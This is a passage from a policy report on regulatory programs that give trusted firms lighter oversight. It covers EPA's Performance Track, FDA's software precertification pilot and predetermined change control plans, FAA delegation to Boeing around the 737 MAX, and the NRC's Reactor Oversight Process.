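That reads too much into the numbers. As Coglianese and Nash point out, a better-than-average facility is not necessarily a top performer, and the auditors did not report how far above average these members were. The average is also a low bar for toxic releases, because a few very large polluters can raise it so far that most plants in the industry fall below it. The comparison suggests that most members were decent performers, but that a sizeable minority of the facilities EPA called leaders were worse than average.

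The auditors recommended clearer goals, better records and a check on how members compared with their peers. They did not recommend closing the program. EPA disputed parts of the analysis but accepted every recommendation.

### Outgoing more than outstanding

Coglianese and Nash conducted the fullest study of who joined the program and why, with partial funding from EPA. They found that EPA had screened applicants without ever comparing them with facilities that did not apply, so it could not know whether the ones it admitted were the best in their industries.

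Performance Track seemed to pick the cleaner applicants. After adjusting for factors such as industry and region, the facilities it admitted released about three million pounds less of toxic chemicals a year than those it did not admit, even though EPA did not use toxic releases as a criterion. But the two groups did not differ statistically significantly in water discharges, or in toxic releases weighted by the danger to people nearby.

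A separate analysis ranked 129 members against all the facilities that had to report toxic releases. About 64 percent of the members fell in the half that posed the greater risk to public health. The ranking did not adjust for a plant's size or industry, so a large chemical plant near a city will rank poorly however well it is managed. The result is therefore not good evidence that members were badly run, but it does make it harder to argue that EPA had found the facilities that did the least harm.

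The researchers next compared members with similar facilities that had never applied. They chose five members at random from one region and matched each with a plant in the same industry that had a similar workforce size, compliance history and surrounding community. All ten plants had clean records for at least two years and some form of environmental management system, and nine of the ten had reduced their toxic releases.

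In interviews, environmental managers at member plants said their bosses strongly supported joining, and several found the decision easy because they already did most of what EPA asked. They described membership as advertising and thought it would earn them some goodwill if a minor violation was discovered. Managers at the other plants said their bosses had little interest in recognition from EPA. They saw the program as a distraction and wanted clear minimum standards from the government instead of a partnership. The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, a short account of the research by the same two authors, reports that these plants also appeared well managed and could have qualified.

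Five pairs is a very small sample. Because the researchers chose plants with similar compliance histories, they could not have found that members had better records. The comparison is more useful for understanding why one of two similar plants joins and the other does not.

The researchers then tested these impressions on a larger group by surveying every facility that had applied and a random sample of facilities in four industries. They received 678 replies. Excluding undelivered surveys, the response rate was 33 percent among applicants and 21 percent in the random sample.

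| Survey question | Applicants | Non-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of government recognition (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the facility seeks the views of community or environmental groups (out of 5) | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Belongs to another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |
| Importance of exemption from inspections (out of 5) | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Areas in which the facility goes beyond the law (out of 9) | 4.7 | 3.4 |

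Coglianese and Nash conclude that "organizational extroversion", a liking for recognition and for dealing with outsiders, set members apart from non-members. The survey supports this. It also shows that the prospect of fewer inspections, the benefit that most resembled earned autonomy, appealed equally to members and non-members, so it did not explain who applied.

The last row of the table points the other way, since applicants reported going beyond the law in more areas. The evidence therefore doesn't show that members were no better than other facilities. But these results are self-reported, which creates a self-selection problem, because the facilities most inclined to advertise their performance were both the ones that applied and the ones likely to describe themselves favorably.

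In the same survey, 52 percent of nonmember respondents had never heard of Performance Track and another 26 percent knew only a little about it. This is evidence against EPA's hope that ordinary facilities would improve to qualify.

### Could a better design have worked?

The RAND Corporation assessed the program for EPA and reported in 2010, after the program had closed. According to Coglianese and Nash, RAND attributed some of the program's problems to its design. EPA had originally planned two levels, with a more demanding "Stewardship Track" above the basic one. It dropped the upper level because it was unclear what to ask of those facilities, and because some officials feared that a higher level would imply that existing members were not at the top. RAND concluded that EPA therefore could not match benefits to performance, since members gained access to the benefits just by being accepted.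 It also found that EPA had not defined its entry criteria well enough, which left it open to the criticism that some members did not deserve their status.

This diagnosis is more hopeful, because EPA could have corrected both faults. It had already learned from experience when it began requiring independent assessments of management systems. A second level with measured performance standards would also have addressed much of the Inspector General's criticism.

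Coglianese and Nash doubt that such changes would have achieved EPA's larger aims. They describe a "participation paradox", in which programs with the greatest rewards attract the fewest members. They argue that officials take a political risk when they exempt a company from a rule, so they demand more proof before offering a larger reward. Companies then find the reward does not cover the extra cost of qualifying. The researchers compared EPA's voluntary programs, some of which are shown here.

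| Program | What a participant had to do | What it received | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunWise | Fill in a form | Information about protection from the sun | About 13,000 |
| 33/50 | Write a letter promising to reduce releases of certain toxic chemicals | A certificate | Nearly 1,300 |
| Performance Track | Meet four criteria and complete a 29-page application | Publicity, low inspection priority, some lighter rules | 547 at closure |
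| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with EPA and local groups | Waivers from specific regulations | About 50 |
| Sustainable Futures | Complete days of training and change how it develops products | Faster relief from some chemical-testing rules | 8 |

Project XL agreements could take a lot of work. The chip maker Intel's agreement took 100 meetings of four to six hours each, and EPA then had to issue a separate regulation for each site.

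In 2005, EPA proposed larger benefits for Performance Track members and met political opposition. An attorney at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sent EPA a 14-page objection, which about 30 other organisations backed. They argued that the entry criteria were too weak to justify further exemptions. EPA then adopted only modest changes, most notably the monthly tank inspections.

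The figures in the table are weaker evidence than they look. SunWise was mainly for schools, while Sustainable Futures was useful only to companies developing new chemicals, so the programs had very different numbers of potential participants. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control for this difference and that they graded each program's rewards and requirements on a crude three-point scale.

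State programs are a fairer test because many let the same facilities choose between levels. In Virginia, the easiest level had 150 members and the most demanding had 38. In Wisconsin, the figures were 82 and 6. North Carolina had 97 facilities at its lowest level and just over a dozen at each of the two higher levels.

Performance Track ended up small without being very selective. A small membership would have suited a program meant only to reward the best facilities, and even a small program can save some inspections. But EPA wanted to change how American industry as a whole behaved, and its managers aimed to raise applications by a quarter every year relative to membership.

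### Closure

The program continued despite the evidence against it. In 2007, the year of the Inspector General's report, EPA admitted 152 facilities, more than in any year since the launch. The program had begun under President Clinton, but by then it was closely associated with the Bush administration, which had promoted it as a way to reduce greenhouse gases without new regulation.

In April 2008, NBC broadcast a report questioning how green the members were. That December, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a front-page investigation headlined "Green Club an EPA Charade". Shiffman (2009) summarised the newspaper's findings in *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program*. Since 2003, members had committed more than 100 violations and paid $15.25 million in fines, and at least a dozen had increased their toxic releases. The newspaper also found that EPA had recruited gift shops and post offices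 to boost membership.

These findings were embarrassing, but they did not test whether the program worked, because they included no comparison with the fines paid by similar companies outside it. DuPont alone accounted for $10.25 million of the fines. EPA had answered earlier complaints about toxic releases by saying that some of the increases came from higher production or new methods of estimating releases.

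Lisa Jackson, whom President Obama would soon choose to run EPA, told the *Inquirer* that Performance Track was "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She took over the agency in January 2009 and announced the program's closure on 16 March. According to EPOnline's *Performance Track May Have Fallen Off Track*, she wrote in her memo only that the program "was developed in a different era and may not speak to today's challenges". She also promised to let RAND finish its study. A senior official told Shiffman that the *Inquirer*'s findings had contributed to the decision, and that the program had benefited business more than the environment.

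Money probably mattered too. Under Bush, the program's budget had grown fourfold to $4.7 million, and some EPA staff thought it was taking resources from ordinary regulation. In 2010 the agency also closed Climate Leaders, another well-known voluntary program. By 2012, however, it had started a new one that gave companies awards for climate leadership.

The change of administration seems to explain the timing best. Weak evidence had left EPA with little to say in the program's defence, but sympathetic leaders had tolerated this for two years. The new leadership needed only a memo and a notice in the *Federal Register*, published on 14 May 2009, to end the program. EPA then removed the markers in its compliance database that identified member facilities to inspectors. All members returned to baseline oversight at once, regardless of their individual records.

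Some members did admire the program. Just before Jackson announced the closure, a spokesman for Lockheed Martin's plant in Moorestown, New Jersey, told Shiffman that the program had led the company to use more recycled paper and turn several acres of the site into bird habitat. Former members and state officials set up the Stewardship Action Council to continue some of the work.

At least 15 states were still running very similar programs in 2014, when Coglianese and Nash published their study. Some of these programs had served as models for Performance Track. States may be better placed than EPA to deliver the benefits they promise, because they issue most of the permits and carry out many of the inspections. EPA never found a reliable way to tell whether a facility performed well or only presented itself well, and states still face that problem.

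## FDA's software precertification pilot, 2017 to 2022, and the narrower scheme that became law

FDA considered giving trusted software companies a shortened product review or none at all, a much larger reward than OSHA or EPA gave members of their programs. FDA developed the idea with nine companies and then stopped, mainly because it lacked the legal powers to run such a program. It had also found that a good opinion of a company could not replace evidence about a particular device. Three months after the pilot closed, Congress authorised a narrower scheme, in which FDA reviews a device together with a list of future updates and the tests each update must pass.

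A company normally needs FDA's permission to sell a medical device that carries more than minimal risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices can instead get 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device is so new that it has no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request, which asks FDA to create a new device category with its own safety conditions.

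An update that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness usually needs a new submission. But a developer may be able to fix an app's fault within days, so a slow review can leave patients using the faulty version longer. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), FDA's final report on the pilot, argued that faster updates could reduce risks to patients as well as speed up innovation.

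### The four planned stages

FDA chose the nine companies from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication. The nine included Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The agency had hoped to launch a first version of the program by the end of 2018. Instead, in January 2019 it published a revised plan, the Working Model, and a plan for testing it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA’s Software Pre-Certification Program* (2019).

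FDA would begin with an "excellence appraisal," in which its staff would look at 12 areas of the company's work, including leadership, risk management, testing and the use of suppliers. *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (Clinical Research News, 2019) outlined two levels of certification for companies that passed. The lower level was for companies with a limited track record in health care, so newcomers could qualify.

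The agency would then place the product in a risk category from an international forum of device regulators, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output affects their care. Software that diagnoses strokes from brain scans belongs in the highest category, while an app that offers background information about a mild condition belongs in the lowest. The company's level and the product's category would determine whether the product needed a review before release.

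If it did, the company would get a streamlined review. FDA's staff would already know how the company wrote and tested its code, so they could focus on matters specific to the product, such as evidence that it worked in patients. They would look more closely at riskier products.

After release, the company would monitor its software in use and share data with FDA on patients' health, users' experience and the software's performance. Device makers already have to report certain injuries and malfunctions, but this would have given FDA much fuller and more current information. FDA's Brendan O'Leary said the vision was to "replace an episodic oversight model with one that’s more continuous", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

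Some people in the industry worried about what they would have to give up in return. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, described the offer as "faster approvals for more FDA authority" in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program* and urged companies to examine it carefully.

### Testing the idea with mock packages

FDA tested the plan with mock packages, each combining the results of an appraisal with the shorter set of documents a certified company would submit. Reviewers tried to reach a decision from each package, and FDA compared the result with an ordinary review of the same product.

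Some of these tests used products that FDA had already reviewed. The others used new products, volunteered by companies that were making De Novo requests for them. FDA still put every real application through the ordinary process, so no product reached patients based on a mock package.

The early results were encouraging. In FDA's *Software Precertification Program 2019 Mid-Year Update* (2019), reviewers generally reported that they could make a decision from a mock package.

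The results reported the following year were less clear. FDA had compared the two kinds of review in stages, masking some of the usual software documents to see whether reviewers could do without them. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers needed different pieces of the masked information in different cases to match the outcome of an ordinary review. Documents linking a product's clinical evidence to its intended use and performance were essential.

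The retrospective tests also showed that reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed its appraisal, which they would simply accept, or a detailed report that they could study alongside the device. A high-level summary, which fell between the two, worked worst because it raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had no first-hand experience of the appraisals.

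Both workable options have drawbacks. A bare statement saves the most time, but any mistake in the appraisal then affects every product the company sells. A detailed report gives reviewers a chance to catch the mistake, but studying it again for each product restores some of the work precertification was supposed to save.

Even a perfect match between mock and ordinary reviews would have shown only that the new process led to the same decisions as the old one, not that the products were safe in use. The tests also couldn't show whether an appraisal would catch a badly run company, because FDA had selected the participants from volunteers. An appraisal that passed everyone might have done just as well with that group. In 2020 FDA was still planning how to test where the pass mark should be.

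### Measuring a good company

The first appraisals were visits of three or four days. FDA staff met software and security engineers, clinical staff, and people from customer service and human resources. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency tried collecting most of the evidence remotely, and in 2020 it thought this could replace a long visit. In 2022 it still found the remote appraisals valuable, but said the visits had gone into considerably more depth.

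The appraisers saw companies at different levels of maturity. Some could show that they followed their written procedures. Others also collected measurements and used them to support the safety of their devices. The most mature could cite specific times when a measurement had led them to improve a device or change how they worked. FDA concluded that it learned more from measurements collected over time than from written procedures alone. This is one of the pilot's most useful findings, because a company may not follow the procedures it writes.

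Deciding which measurements to use was harder. FDA gathered more than 250 candidate indicators from the companies, public comments, a workshop and published research. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, user adherence, regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something else), releases, rollbacks to earlier versions, services and security. Many of the indicators overlapped, and companies used different names and formulas for similar things.

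| Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Complaints ÷ units sold in the same period |
| Critical defect rate | Critical defects ÷ all reported defects |
| Success in fixing defects | (Resolved defects − reopened defects) ÷ resolved defects |
| Deployment failures | Failed releases in the past 30 days |

Simple formulas like these can mislead a regulator who wants to compare companies. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 recorded defects are critical, a rate of 10 percent. If its testers then record another 100 minor defects they had previously ignored, the rate falls to 5 percent, although the product is no safer. A company that makes it easy to complain may also look worse than one that makes it difficult. An indicator can help a company track its own progress and still be a poor basis for deciding which companies to trust.

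Companies collected plenty of data on how people used their software and how well it ran, but FDA reported in 2020 that measures of health benefits were harder to identify. This gap is serious for diagnostic software, because a program that misses a tumour can run well and attract no complaints when neither the patient nor the doctor knows the tumour is there.

The approach rested on the premise, stated in FDA's final report, that rigorous processes lead to safe and effective software. That is plausible, and FDA observed that participants relied on indicators associated with good products. But it did not report testing whether companies with better indicators made safer devices, and nine companies were almost certainly too few for such a test.

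### Legal obstacles and missing evidence

FDA's stated reason for ending the pilot was legal. The agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers.

The limit of nine participants came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies. FDA could presumably have sought approval for a larger group.

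FDA also formally limited the pilot to De Novo requests, which left it with too few devices to test the program broadly. When FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets conditions called special controls, which also apply to later devices that rely on the first one as their predicate. Any special controls written for the pilot would therefore have applied to companies that had never taken part in it.

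FDA also could not make participants hand over information that existing law did not already require. They volunteered a good deal, but the agency found it hard to combine what different companies supplied into a method it could apply consistently.

Congress could remove all of these obstacles, but a new law would not resolve the problems with evidence that FDA also found. One problem was that the appraisals' findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions, because FDA had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria so as not to constrain the design too early. FDA concluded that any permanent program would need criteria set in advance and specially trained teams. This problem would be fairly easy to fix, though a company that knows the criteria can prepare for them.

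The other finding is a more basic problem for precertification. FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". It considered these reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. The words "for all" leave open whether an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices. But FDA was not yet ready to say even which low-risk devices could go on sale after an appraisal alone.

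This is what one would expect from the information an appraisal provides. A company may handle defects in much the same way across all its products, so a regulator can examine that process once and reuse the results. But whether an algorithm can detect an irregular heartbeat in elderly patients depends on the algorithm and the patients, and a company with excellent engineers and careful managers can still misjudge it. Cybersecurity also varies between devices, partly because they connect to different systems.

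The two sets of problems are related, since a larger pilot with compulsory data might have shown that some indicators do predict safety, and might have identified low-risk devices for which an appraisal was enough. But FDA would still have needed clinical evidence for many other devices.

FDA therefore suggested a more modest approach for the future. Companies making devices at any level of risk could undergo an appraisal by the agency or by an outside body it had accredited. FDA could then review fewer devices individually and concentrate the remaining reviews on clinical performance, cybersecurity and anything else an appraisal could not reveal.

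### Objections and defences

Critics had raised both kinds of problem years earlier. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to FDA with questions about the pilot. The agency replied in detail in June 2019, but the senators still doubted that the planned system could adequately protect the public and that FDA had authority to run the pilot under existing law, according to a press release from Smith's office, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA’s Oversight*.

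At least one medical technology group shared politicians' doubts about FDA's authority and argued that the agency should have to get approval from Congress before launching the program, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*.

In its final report, FDA partly agreed with the senators. It accepted that it would need new powers for the full program and could not yet rely on appraisals alone. The pilot was easier to defend because every real product had still gone through an ordinary review.

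Precertification still had supporters after the pilot ended. Steve Silverman, in *Digital Health Precertification*, argues that it deserves another attempt with more support from Congress. He used to be FDA's head of compliance for medical devices, so this is not just an industry view. Trying again is reasonable if the aim is a better test. A law that let FDA study more companies and require comparable data could settle questions that the pilot could not. But the pilot's results would not justify letting certified companies skip device reviews straight away.

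### Approving future changes to a device

On 29 December 2022, Congress instead gave FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe updates a company intends to make to a device after it goes on sale. FDA had proposed such plans for AI devices in an April 2019 discussion paper, while the precertification pilot was running.

U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* lets a company make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan FDA has approved. FDA can approve the plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes, so a company cannot market an inadequate product by promising to improve it later. FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended.

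Another clause requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its device with the predicate as FDA originally reviewed it, not with a version its maker has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes could shift the standard for a whole type of device without FDA reviewing any of the intermediate versions. A changed version can serve as a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

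The law covers medical devices in general, but FDA's detailed advice is for those that use AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected from it. It also says how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically and whether every site will get the same version. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.
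- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the data used for training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the company makes all of them, since changes that are harmless individually may not be harmless together.

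FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA authorises both, the company can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol.

### Updating an intensive care alarm

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as a patient's heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. False alarms waste staff's time and may teach them to ignore real ones. The software's developer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

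Its plan therefore requires the new version to produce significantly fewer false alarms than the original. The new version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must also stay within a stated margin of the original's.

FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software detects 90 percent of episodes and the plan allows a margin of three percentage points. The company must show, with statistical confidence, that the new version detects more than 87 percent.

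Suppose the company then tests the new version on 400 episodes and detects 358 of them, or 89.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 86.5 to 92.5 percent. The update fails because the lower end is below 87 percent. If the company had detected 895 of 1,000 episodes, also 89.5 percent, the larger sample would have narrowed the interval to about 87.6 to 91.4 percent, and the update would have met the sensitivity condition.

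The company has to choose its methods and pass marks before it sees the results, so it cannot widen the margin later to let a disappointing model pass. If the new version passes on both sensitivity and false alarms, the company does not need a new submission, but it updates the labelling, tells users about the change and keeps a record.

If a version fails, the protocol should commit the company to recording the failure and withholding the update. FDA allows a retest when the company traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That exception is sensible, but a company that retests often enough may eventually pass by luck, so a regulator would want to see the failed tests as well as the final pass.

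In FDA's extension of the example, the company discovers during retraining that its model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. It needs a new submission because the plan did not mention this ability or say how to test it, even though the ability might be very valuable and the software is no worse at its original job.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and FDA thinks it can rarely assess in advance a change to the patients or conditions the device is indicated for. Two more of the agency's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan can and cannot cover.

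| Device | Change the company can make under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care staff | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a thermal camera, or offering a version directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining to improve results for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the company judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

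The ventilator example shows that FDA is approving a method as well as a result. Even if the retrained software performs better, the company cannot rely on the plan once it departs from the agreed test. If the company releases a significant change outside the plan without a new authorisation, FDA can ask a court to stop sales or have the devices seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission.

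The plans work best when a company knows what it wants to improve and can define success beforehand. This is often possible for a device with a single medical purpose but much harder for a general-purpose AI model, which may gain abilities its developer did not plan.

FDA has been more tentative about devices that keep learning and update themselves automatically. It will consider plans for them, but suggests companies set clear limits on the automatic changes.

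### Current guidance and the role of a company's record

By December 2024, FDA had reviewed a number of plans, mostly for devices that use machine learning, and it reported strong interest in them. It expected a good deal of discussion with companies while they gained experience. If FDA cannot resolve its concerns about a plan, it may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan.

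FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts and covers premarket approval, 510(k) clearance and De Novo requests. It also explains the labelling and quality-system obligations for companies with a plan, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The plans still place a fair amount of trust in the company, which collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. FDA does not intend to review changes afterwards if they followed the plan, although it wants a summary of them in the company's next submission for the device. Until then, the evidence is mainly in the company's own records.

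This is why the company's quality system, its procedures for designing and making devices, still matters. If FDA finds that the manufacturing of a high-risk device does not comply with the agency's quality rules, it must refuse to approve a plan submitted with an application for premarket approval. For a device seeking 510(k) clearance, it may refuse when the company's failures are substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. FDA can base that refusal on the company's regulatory history, but a good history does not exempt the device or its planned changes from review.

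The 2022 provision gives FDA no power to certify companies. On its page about the closed pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, FDA still states that the broader approach "would require a legislative change".

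## Two comparisons from high-hazard industries: Boeing and nuclear power plants

OSHA and EPA ran their programs for industries with thousands of sites, few of which could cause a catastrophe. Airliner manufacturing and nuclear power are more like frontier AI. Both have few firms, their disasters are rare but can kill hundreds of people, and their regulators depend heavily on what the companies' own engineers know.

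US regulators have handled this dependence in different ways. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relies on data from plant owners, but it keeps its own inspectors at every plant and sends more when a plant's performance declines.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

An airliner needs two main approvals from the FAA. A type certificate approves the design. An airworthiness certificate, issued at the end of production, confirms that an individual plane is safe to operate.

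The FAA can delegate aircraft certification work through its current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it created in 2005. Boeing's ODA unit consists of its own employees, known during the 737 MAX project as authorized representatives, who check designs, tests and finished planes against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA is supposed to review their work according to risk, and it still issues the type certificate. The FAA was meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

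Aviation regulators around the world delegate work in this way because manufacturers' engineers know the products best. The FAA had done so for more than 50 years, and its safety record looked excellent. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total.

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

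### What the inquiries found

Both crashes began with a faulty sensor. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that compensated by pushing the nose down. MCAS could activate on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing had not told MAX pilots that it existed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

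The FAA gave Boeing more of the certification work as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. An international review cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated those too. So the FAA had a principle of keeping critical items for itself, but did not stick to it.

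The FAA's Boeing office also had only about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee roughly 1,500 representatives. The engineers had their own certification work too.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, which were later central to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and they never reached the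 FAA.

Some of this broke no rules. Boeing did not have to share the simulator result. The FAA had representatives inside the company who could see the problem, but it often did not require them to report what they knew.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators found similar weaknesses. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its staff were independent enough. A Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether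 the MAX could fly again.

It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to delegation. The House committee accepted that delegation did not explain all of the MAX's problems. Boeing made the design error and chose to present MCAS as part of an older function, partly to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. FAA engineers given the same description might have missed the danger too. The FAA's offices shared information poorly, and its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. But delegation made it less likely that anyone independent of Boeing would examine the design closely enough to see that the description was misleading.

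The FAA also had reasons to be wary of Boeing before it approved the MAX. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations, many of them about its failure to fix known problems. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. Yet the FAA kept delegating MAX work to Boeing the following year. Early in 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits months or years after a design decision were unlikely to catch unsafe features. The FAA had come to depend on delegation to Boeing to get its work done, so Boeing's poor record did little to reduce its trusted status.

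### What the FAA took back, and what it returned

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing kept its ODA and continued to certify its other models, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing Can Certify Its Own Planes For Safety Again*.

The FAA's checks of each finished plane were a poor match for what had gone wrong with the MAX. The danger was in the design, so even a perfectly built MAX had it and would have passed a careful check. The FAA could confirm that Boeing had made the required repairs, but its checks could not reveal another design error.

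Congress addressed the design side in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA back a role in approving individual representatives. The law also allowed larger fines for companies that pressure them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving such pressure.

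Then in January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. By then the FAA had been issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself for more than four years, so this plane had passed the agency's own final check. An inspector may not be able to see an assembly mistake in a finished plane if parts installed later cover it.

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* reports that the agency grounded 171 planes, stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. These measures addressed the fault more directly than the final check did. The production limit also cost Boeing sales, which probably made it a stronger incentive than a fine of a few million dollars.

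The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had set no criteria for Boeing to regain its powers and had poorly handled allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

The FAA returned them in stages:

- In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.
- From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 planes on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) used the time it saved to put more inspectors on critical stages of assembly. They also looked at whether Boeing's workers could report safety problems without fear of retribution.
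- From 20 July 2026, Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models again. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen comparable findings whether Boeing or its own staff issued them.

Two weeks before the alternating weeks began, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The violations included interfering with safety officials' independence and presenting two unairworthy planes for certification. They were at least 18 months old, so the two decisions do not necessarily conflict, but the timing makes it harder to see what standard Boeing had met.

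Alternating the weeks was a clever test because the same factories built the planes in both sets of weeks, which largely avoids the self-selection that spoils most evidence about trusted firms. But Boeing's staff knew whose week it was and that the FAA would compare the results. The test could show whether they were as strict as the FAA at the final check, but not whether either would catch a hidden defect or whether Boeing's representatives could be trusted to assess a new design. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures.

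The stronger argument for returning these powers is that FAA inspectors are more useful earlier in production. The FAA also has too few of them, and a Transportation Department watchdog told Congress in March 2026 that the shortage made it difficult to complete all required inspections (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026). Meanwhile, the FAA has let MAX production rise from 38 to 47 planes a month (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

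### How the NRC grades a reactor

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Under the previous system, it rated each reactor about once every two years and could put poor performers on a watch list without doing much else. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on the list, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The group often criticizes the nuclear industry, but it considers the new process an improvement because the NRC now rates reactors every three months and has to respond to bad results.

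The process starts with two kinds of evidence. Plant owners send the NRC nearly 20 performance indicators every quarter. These cover seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, including the systems that limit accidents, radiation protection and security. One long-standing indicator counts sudden unplanned shutdowns:

rate = (unplanned shutdowns in the past year ÷ hours the reactor was running) × 7,000

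A rate of up to 3 is green, the best color. A rate above 3 is white, above 6 yellow, and above 25 red. A reactor with four sudden shutdowns in 8,000 hours of operation would have a rate of 3.5, which is white.

The second kind of evidence comes from NRC inspectors. Resident inspectors work permanently at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. Together they spend about 2,500 hours a year on baseline inspections at a large plant, according to AI Analytics' *Technical writing*. They also check the indicators that owners report.

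The NRC gives each inspection finding a color according to how much it matters for safety. For many findings, analysts estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. White goes up to one in 100,000, yellow goes up to one in 10,000, and anything higher is red.

This partly answers Gunningham's objection to risk ranking where disasters are rare, because the NRC can estimate risk without waiting for accidents to happen. If a backup pump would have failed when needed, analysts can identify the accidents it is meant to stop and estimate how much its loss raised the chance of core damage. They can do this because engineers have studied these reactors for decades and have good data on how often pumps and valves fail. The estimate will still be wrong if the model leaves out a way for the plant to fail.

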